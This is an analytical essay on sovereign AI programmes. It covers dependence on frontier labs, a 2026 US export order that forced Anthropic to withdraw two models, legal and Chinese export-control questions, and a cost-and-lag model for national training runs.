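# Will national sovereign AI programmes reduce dependence on frontier labs or entrench it?

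## What are governments building, and what does it mean to depend on a frontier lab?

Sovereign AI is governments' name for the AI models, data centres and datasets they fund to rely less on foreign suppliers. By foreign suppliers they mostly mean frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. The number of these government projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

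Whether this spending makes a country independent depends on what it relied on foreigners for, and working that out requires knowing something about what goes into an AI service.

### The stack and the life of a model

The layers of technology behind an AI service are called the AI stack. At the bottom are specialised chips, housed in data centres that a government can own or rent as a cloud service. Above them are the data that developers train models on, the models themselves, and the applications that civil servants and citizens use. The number of layers varies by source. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a five-layer version that starts with energy, while *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) lists eight layers, including education and cybersecurity. The small number of suppliers near the bottom matters more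 than the exact number of layers. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with China's 15 percent, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute.

A model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Training has several stages. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights until it is good at predicting what comes next. This is the most expensive stage and the main reason developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

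A model that has only been pre-trained can continue any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. So the developer fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples and graded answers. The developer makes most alignment choices at this stage, such as which requests the model refuses, whose instructions it follows when two conflict, and how it describes a disputed border. Some are made earlier, when the developer chooses the text for pre-training.

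Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Every reply uses chips, so a country needs them for as long as it uses the model. Inference has also become more important, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from extra computing at the time of use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A country with excellent weights but few chips will get less out of the model than its developer does.

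### Four ways for a ministry to get an AI assistant

Take a social-security ministry that wants an assistant to draft replies to benefit claims.

The simplest course is to buy a foreign service. The ministry's software sends each claim to the lab's servers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and a draft comes back. The lab did the pre-training and fine-tuning, runs the inference, and chooses when to retire a version. The ministry writes instructions, within limits the lab sets. OpenAI has been piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia, and its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The United Arab Emirates seems to have wanted more than that. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized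 ChatGPT version* quotes no officials but cites a person who worked on the project, who said the country hoped for a chatbot in line with the monarchy's politics. A government in this position can bargain over the model's behaviour but little else.

The ministry could instead download an open-weight model and run it on machines in its own country, without involving the developer in inference. Developers cannot recall open weights after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a danger because it makes misuse harder to stop, but it is the main attraction for a ministry that fears losing access. The hardware is a serious obstacle, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the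 memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and processing claims would require more.

Once the ministry has the weights, it can also fine-tune the model on its own statutes, case files and past letters to bring it closer to the ministry's language and procedures. The ministry is still building on the foreign developer's pre-training and post-training. Most government model projects that disclose a foreign base have taken this approach, usually with an American model.

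Finally, a national developer can start from random weights and carry out every stage itself. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom built South Korea's A.X K1 this way. Pre-training the 519-billion-parameter model took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

A project can also move from one arrangement towards another. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that updates, further training on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually introduce foreign dependence into a model that began without it. Besides controlling the weights at launch, a country therefore needs somebody at home who can retrain and audit the model for as long as the ministry uses it.

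### Four tests of dependence

"Dependence" covers several different troubles, and four tests help to separate them.

One test of dependence is whether the supplier or its government can withdraw the good. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can force the withdrawal of a model sold as a service at any time, without notice and usually without contractual remedy for the customer.

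A government depends less on a lab if it has a substitute that does the job well enough and would not be lost for the same reason as the lab. Two American labs are good substitutes for each other if the worry is a price rise or a bankruptcy, but poor ones if it is an order from the US government.

Song and colleagues warn of governments locked into systems that have become too expensive and too politically difficult to change. Besides spending money, a government that switches systems needs staff to rewrite instructions and retest every use, and its service is worse while they do this.

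Depending on a frontier lab can also mean letting it decide how the system behaves. This is easy to overlook, because a supplier can be perfectly reliable for decades and still make all the decisions in another country about what the system refuses, what it prioritises and which viewpoints it expresses.

Here is my reading of the four arrangements against the tests, for the model layer unless the cell mentions another.

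| Arrangement | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Is there a substitute? | What does switching cost? | Who decides how it behaves? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign service | Yes, at once | Another lab's service, or open weights if the ministry has chips | Low for a chat window, high for software built around one model | The lab, within limits it sets for customers |
| Foreign open weights, run at home | Not the copy in hand; future versions, yes | Other open-weight models | Moderate: the machines stay, the testing starts again | The foreign developer by default; the ministry adds instructions and filters |
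| Fine-tuned foreign weights | Not the copy in hand; future versions, yes | Another base model | Higher: the ministry must repeat the fine-tuning as well | Shared, in proportions that need measuring |
| From-scratch model | Not the weights; chips for the next model, yes | Foreign open weights or a foreign service | Modest for users; the developer loses its investment | The national developer |

The largest step is between the first two rows. Once a ministry has a copy of the weights and machines to run them on, nobody abroad can stop the assistant overnight. Fine-tuning and from-scratch training add little further protection against such a shutdown. They mainly add what the last column shows, along with the ability to make a successor if foreign developers stop releasing their weights.

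It would be convenient to add all this up into one score, and Singh and Sengupta do so. They rate a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), model autonomy (M) and normative alignment (N), the last meaning how far local languages and values shape the system. Sovereignty is then a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights w add up to 1.

Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. Model autonomy also gets a bonus of θ·D·C, where θ measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other, so the bonus vanishes if either is missing. That seems right, since data can't train a model without chips. But the overall score is a weighted sum, so with equal weights, a country with no computing at all and near-perfect marks elsewhere would score almost 0.75, even though it could not run a single model. Strength at one layer doesn't make up for a cut-off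 at another, so it is safer to apply the tests to each layer separately and not add up the results.

The tests also don't measure how much a country benefits from AI. A government that used none would depend on no one. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, argues in the foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues that failing to obtain and use the best systems is itself among the greatest threats to sovereignty. Some governments will reasonably accept dependence in return for capability.

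### What "sovereign AI" means to the people who want it

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes hard AI sovereignty, in which every component of a country's AI stack is domestic, from a soft version, in which the government accepts foreign components but keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over them. Almost no one who has studied the matter thinks more than one or two countries could achieve the hard version. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examine the stack from minerals to talent and find choke points that make full control infeasible for almost every country. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means mapping the dependencies at each layer and then spreading them over more suppliers and partners.

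Their report comes from Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Both list Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among their donors, and these companies would rather sell AI to governments than see them build their own. Both institutions say donations do not influence their findings. Woodward and Rogoyski, at the University of Surrey, reach a similar conclusion. They think most states can gain control over inference, deployment, data and governance but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

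Most definitions of AI sovereignty now centre on choice. Belli defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Stanford HAI defines it as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary. The headline of *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) includes a plainer version, "You don’t want to be tethered to anybody else".

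I find the soft meaning more useful, but it lets nearly any purchase pass for an increase in choice. Technology firms have taken advantage of this. Song and colleagues describe "sovereignty as a service", in which a foreign company sells a local cloud or a bundle of hardware that looks like autonomy but deepens reliance on the seller. The four tests make the soft meaning stricter, because a programme counts as widening choice only if it changes the answer to at least one of them.

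Governments want sovereign AI for reasons that overlap, and the reasons call for different things:

- Security. Ministries handling military or health data don't want a foreign company, or a foreign court, to have access to it. They also want critical systems to keep working in a crisis. Local servers help with the first worry. They help with the second only if the model on them can run without its developer.
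- The economy. Governments hope to keep jobs, firms and profits at home. The UK government put £500 million behind a Sovereign AI Unit for British start-ups, saying that the country must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".
- Language and culture. Singapore's SEA-LION models aim partly to avoid what Tanner and colleagues quote as a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models built to follow "core socialist" values.
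- Autonomy. Some governments simply see danger in needing either Washington or Beijing.

A fine-tuned foreign model might satisfy a government that mainly wants AI that works well in Thai or Swahili, but it would do much less for one that wants a domestic industry. These aims can also conflict. Stanford HAI gives the example of strict rules for keeping data in the country, which may strengthen a regulator while holding back research and even introducing security weaknesses.

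### What the 184 projects are

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most systematic count of what governments are paying for. It includes a project only if it meets three conditions. The government must back the project with both a document (a law, contract, grant or named strategy) and a material contribution. The project must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. It must also involve real investment in infrastructure, models or data, with a minimum of $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data where the budget is public. Infrastructure must be in the country or its region. The index starts in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and excludes the United States and China.

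The index also leaves out contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf AI services. That makes sense for a list of things governments build, but it excludes the most common form of reliance on a frontier lab, a ministry paying for an API. If a country added five projects and doubled its spending on ChatGPT in the same year, the index would record only the projects.

Project counts are also a poor guide to size. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud counts as one project, and so does a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million. According to CNAS, the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals include both money already spent and announced plans, some of which may never happen.

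For most governments, sovereign AI so far means a data centre, often one full of foreign equipment. Governments launched 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, after a record 51 in the previous half-year. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects, up from 62 percent, and CNAS puts data projects at just 5 percent. Since 2022, 59 percent of projects have been infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data. Four in ten countries with projects have only one. India has the most, with 11, and is one of only a handful, along with South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, with current programmes in computing, models and data.

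A growing share of the model projects start from random weights. CNAS puts the share at about 40 percent, a new high, and says the number of such models has roughly doubled every year as governments worry about losing access to foreign providers. The index's own page lists 21 from-scratch projects among approximately 63 model projects, which is a third. I think the true share is somewhere between the two. CNAS applies "trained from scratch" to any project that trains new base weights, whoever made the chips, so A.X K1 fully qualifies despite its Nvidia hardware.

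## How can access to a foreign model be taken away?

In June 2026, the US government put two of Anthropic's models under export control, and customers in allied countries could not use them for nearly three weeks. Until then, the risk of losing access to a foreign model had been mostly hypothetical.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

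Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours of the order, though in principle it could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Customers who rented the models through a cloud company also lost access. The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the model's supplier had to comply with the order, so customers of the major cloud platforms all lost the models at the same time. A ministry that had spread its work over two clouds as a precaution would have lost the models on both the same evening.

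Commerce cited national security and gave Anthropic no details. The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as relayed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get round its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

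Anthropic disputed most of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, amounting to a request that the model read some code and repair the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company wrote that recalling models over such findings would practically stop new releases across the industry. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

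Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones did, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is correct, the order kept a German hospital from using Fable because of an ability the hospital could have got from a Chinese model.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Fortune (2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform waited longer. Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its Mythos partners abroad.

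Fable also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests it blocks. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly different product, after negotiations between an American company and the American government in which they took no part.

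Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that businesses using the models in production had to stop mid-task. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. A social-security ministry that had built its claims assistant on Opus 4.8 would not have been affected. The episode is good evidence that access can end quickly, but we can infer rather little from it about the harm to a government that lost a model it had relied on for years.

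### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national.

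In the letter, Commerce relied on two provisions. One authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision does not seem to cover uses such as a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence has some factual basis but finds no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for everyone.

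The central dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the weights never leave the lab's servers. Under the regulations, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country only if it has "released" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic released nothing, because BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown notes that BIS also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

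Commerce could answer that access leaks technology through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A rival that asked Fable enough questions could copy some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version that computers run. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, but the rule on releases to foreigners expressly excludes compiled programs.

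Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. This seems more promising for Commerce, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

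The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it covers chips and servers and does not resolve the question about models. The legal doubts offer foreign governments little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite thinking it was wrong, and restoring access through a lawsuit would be slow.

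The order may also have had causes unrelated to foreigners. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Just Security mentions unproven speculation that the government was targeting the company. Still, a customer abroad could lose a service because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

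### Later, narrower and conditional access

Serving some customers first is an easier and less crude way to limit access than a complete shutdown. On 26 June, the day of the second Commerce letter, OpenAI, at Washington's request, gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called the restriction short-term and expected to widen access within weeks.

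Such staging may become routine. An executive order of 2 June told US agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Compliance Week. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

A few weeks' delay matters far more in cybersecurity than in a ministry that drafts letters, because whoever gets the model first can find and repair flaws in their own systems before others have the means to look for them. The organisations that regained access to Mythos on 26 June were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. A European grid operator had to keep searching for the same kinds of flaws with weaker tools.

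Identity checks also limit access, and they could make future cut-offs more likely. After the June order, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig told companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. The June directive hurt Americans as much as anyone, which presumably added to the pressure to end it. A lab that can sort its users by nationality could cut off foreigners, or the citizens of a single country, without cutting off its home market.

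In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and divided countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies in the top one. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before the main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski expect selective access to return as a bargaining tool, with governments having to accept conditions such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States.

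Ordinary terms of service can also exclude a customer. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A health ministry whose own rules forbid this can't use the model.

### What a downloaded copy protects

None of these measures can stop a model that a ministry already runs on its own machines. The US government had the same problem with encryption in the 1990s. It classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

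Downloaded models become outdated, though. A ministry that downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 will probably want a better model by 2030, and Moonshot will decide whether to offer a successor that anyone can download.

Developers that have released open weights sometimes keep later models closed. Meta was an early leader in open weights with its Llama models, but it did not release the weights of its later model Muse Spark. Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies that took over the lead, has kept some of its Qwen models closed. These decisions did not take away models that people already had, but a national project that planned to move to each new Llama or Qwen model now has to find another base or stay on an older one.

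The developer also chooses the licence, and can change it from one version to the next. Kimi K3's licence contains a commercial clause, which matters more to a national champion that wants to sell services built on the model than to a ministry using it internally. Some terms depend on where the user is. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, withheld the rights to the image-reading models from companies based in the European Union. If a user breaks such terms, the developer can't switch off their copy, but it can sue.

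Governments can also restrict access to open-weight models. In July 2026 reports emerged that the United States was considering such restrictions on Chinese models. The Little Tech Association objected in a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, arguing that safeguards should depend on a model's capability, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open weights, mainly because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, were arguing the opposite in Washington that same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

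An American restriction could affect a ministry in Nairobi that gets its models from a US-based repository such as Hugging Face or runs them on an American cloud, even though it would not directly bind the ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights they have lawfully obtained and keep the capacity to run them, so that their access doesn't depend on a distribution channel staying open.

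Beijing could do more to reduce the supply of open-weight models, since the best ones are now Chinese. In June, officials began closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the talks involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

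The draft that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October is much milder than that last option. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The prohibitions cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs, as Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign governments were unlikely to obtain these technologies even without a ban.

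Two exclusions matter more to foreign users. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

The Chinese ministries would control the transfer of the technology behind a running service but leave the service alone. Washington did nearly the reverse in June, when the Commerce Department stopped people abroad from using one. The Chinese approach is awkward for a government that wants independence, because it would need Beijing's permission to install an unpublished model containing restricted technology in its own data centre. It could go on sending its data to a Chinese developer's servers, but the developer can end that arrangement at any moment.

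The exemption for published technology should protect Kimi K3 and the other models that Chinese developers have already released, but it doesn't oblige anyone to release new ones. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases would need a licence. The ministries took comments until 15 November and are to announce a final version after that, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Developers have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, cautions that an export control usually isn't a ban.

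### Would the labs give up the revenue?

Many people doubt that access will be taken away often, because the labs need foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski take this argument seriously. A growing share of the American labs' revenue comes from users abroad, which gives the labs a commercial reason not to withdraw a service.

This looks right as a prediction about the labs. Anthropic protested against the directive, apologised to its customers and worked to restore access. The government also had commercial reasons to settle, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein observed three days into the shutdown. These commercial incentives probably helped to keep the shutdown short, but they didn't prevent it because the decision wasn't Anthropic's to make.

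Foreign revenue also protects some customers better than others. A worldwide cut-off puts all of a lab's foreign income at risk, so it is hard to sustain. The European Union or Japan might reasonably count on being too valuable to lose, but cutting off one small country, such as Estonia or Kenya, would cost the lab almost nothing.

The labs' need for money is also a risk. Woodward and Rogoyski consider them commercially fragile, with investment and borrowing far ahead of earnings. They think a failing lab is more likely to be bought than to close, but a new owner could change the prices and terms.

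The risk of losing customers for good may be the stronger restraint. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead.

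Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The US government has good reason not to provoke the same reaction in AI. But the threat to leave only works for customers who have an alternative, and Galileo took many years to build.

A long, worldwide cut-off therefore seems unlikely. Delays, extra conditions and orders aimed at a single country would hurt the labs far less, so foreign governments have more reason to prepare for those.

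## What does it cost to train a national model, and how far behind the frontier does it land?

A government that expects delays, conditions or a cut-off can prepare by training its own model, and a modest one has become cheap. Kan, Wang and Patel report in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026) that the South Korean start-up Motif spent about $15 million on computing for its Motif 3 model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

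Motif's figure covers one model, while Anthropic's also covers answering customers' requests and research on future models.

### What the price includes

The cost people quote for a model is often that of the final training run, which produces the weights the developer releases. This part of the cost is fairly easy to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of calculations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price of renting the chip, which they put at $1.50 to $3.

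Switzerland's Apertus is a good example because its developers have been unusually open about how they built it. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The final run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost between $9 million and $18 million at Denain and Wu's prices.

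Experiments usually cost much more than the final training run. Developers test ideas on small models, generate training data, and train models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 percent of it went on final runs. They put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. At those ratios, a developer with a $15 million final run would have spent between $66 million and $156 million on research computing in total.

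Apertus seems to have needed far fewer experiments. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the model and related research used over 10 million chip-hours, so the final run may have used more than half of that. A follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. It might also skip them because it can't afford them, and end up with a worse model.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that staff and chips were the biggest costs of leading models such as GPT-4. The budgets of national projects often leave out staff costs, since universities and public laboratories already pay the researchers. The blog post *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026) mentions a seed grant of 20 million Swiss francs for the initiative behind Apertus, and says the initiative has over 800 affiliated researchers. That is less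 than 25,000 francs each, so other budgets must be covering most of their salaries.

Training data can be nearly free or very expensive. The Apertus team used public data and respected website owners' wishes about copying. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on.

Someone also has to pay to run the finished model. Training accounted for only about $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. A national project can publish the weights and leave users to pay for running the model, but then fewer people will use it. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, lists no public API for the original Apertus. The supercomputing centre has since opened a service for version 1.5, but only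 to its own users and Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026).

### Two trends that pull in opposite directions

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. Epoch's other figures roughly agree. The computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so the cost of training should grow about 3.4 times a year.

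The cost of individual training runs may be growing more slowly than leading labs' total spending on computing. Using Epoch's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. Total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But leading labs rarely publish what a run cost, so the database could be missing the most expensive ones.

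Meanwhile, matching a given older model keeps getting cheaper as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch estimate that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, each year.

Newer estimates are higher. The best guess in Epoch's essay on software progress is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that used the least computing to reach each level of a benchmark index. The evidence for all of these numbers is poor. Few developers publish how much computing they used, and a model can do well on a benchmark because its developer trained it for that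 benchmark. The range still matters a lot to a follower, because its lag behind the frontier depends on the rate of progress.

### Turning a budget into a lag

Suppose the leading model costs C to train today, and a follower has a budget of B. Frontier costs grow g times a year, so the leading model of L years ago cost C/g^L. Since then, reaching its level has become h^L times cheaper, so today it would cost C/(g·h)^L. The follower can afford the level at which this equals B. Solving for L gives the lag in years:

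L = log(C/B) / log(g·h)

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest models to cost about $1 billion by 2027. If the frontier model costs that much (C) and the follower's budget (B) is $15 million, C is 67 times B. With g = 3.5 and h = 2.83, g·h is 9.9, and the lag is about 1.8 years.

The same calculation for larger budgets and for the newer estimates of h gives these lags, in years:

| Training budget | h = 2.83 | h = 10 | h = 60 |
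| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 million | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| $100 million | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $300 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Extra lag each year on a fixed budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each further reduction in the lag behind the frontier costs more. On the older estimate of h, raising spending from $15 million to $100 million cuts the lag by about ten months, and spending another $200 million cuts it by less than six.

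A country that trains a new model every year on the same budget still falls further behind the frontier, because C keeps growing. Its lag increases by log(g)/log(g·h), or about half a year, every year. If a country trains one model and then stops, its lag increases by a full year every year.

To stay a constant distance behind the frontier, a national programme must increase its budget as fast as the frontier labs do. If budgets grow 3.5 times a year, $15 million becomes $184 million after two years and about $2.25 billion after four, so the low price of a first national model is a poor guide to the cost of a lasting programme.

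The answer depends heavily on what C includes. Motif's $15 million includes experiments, but the $1 billion covers only a final run. If final runs are about a tenth of a frontier lab's research computing, as at OpenAI, a fairer C is $10 billion, and the lag rises from 1.8 to 2.8 years. The 2.8-year figure is probably too pessimistic, since a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

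Slower growth at the frontier puts a follower further behind today but makes its lag grow more slowly. If g is 2, as Poleg's chart suggests, the $15 million follower is about 2.4 years behind, because one has to go back further to find a frontier model that it could match today. On a fixed budget, its lag grows by only 0.4 years each year.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a follower benefits from better methods as much as the leaders do, which is doubtful because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch's essay gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one set of experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design on a very small run and 26 times as efficient on a run with thirty times more computing. A national project with a small budget may therefore have a lower h than the frontier labs.

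Know-how spreads from leading AI labs to their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can also read the followers' papers and outbid them for staff. Even adjusted for living costs, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese lab DeepSeek does. Most national projects would struggle to match even DeepSeek's salaries.

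Frontier labs also learn from their customers. A lab whose model answers millions of coding requests a day can see where the model fails, but a model that only a few ministries use gives its developer much less of this information.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade, adds another cost. It needs many tasks, software to run them in and a lot of inference, and it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The older estimates of h come mostly from pre-training, so they are of little use for judging how quickly this stage is getting cheaper.

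AI systems now do some of the research. A frontier lab can run more copies of a better model than a follower can, so the gap could widen even if both budgets grew at the same rate. In April 2026, Epoch described this effect as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

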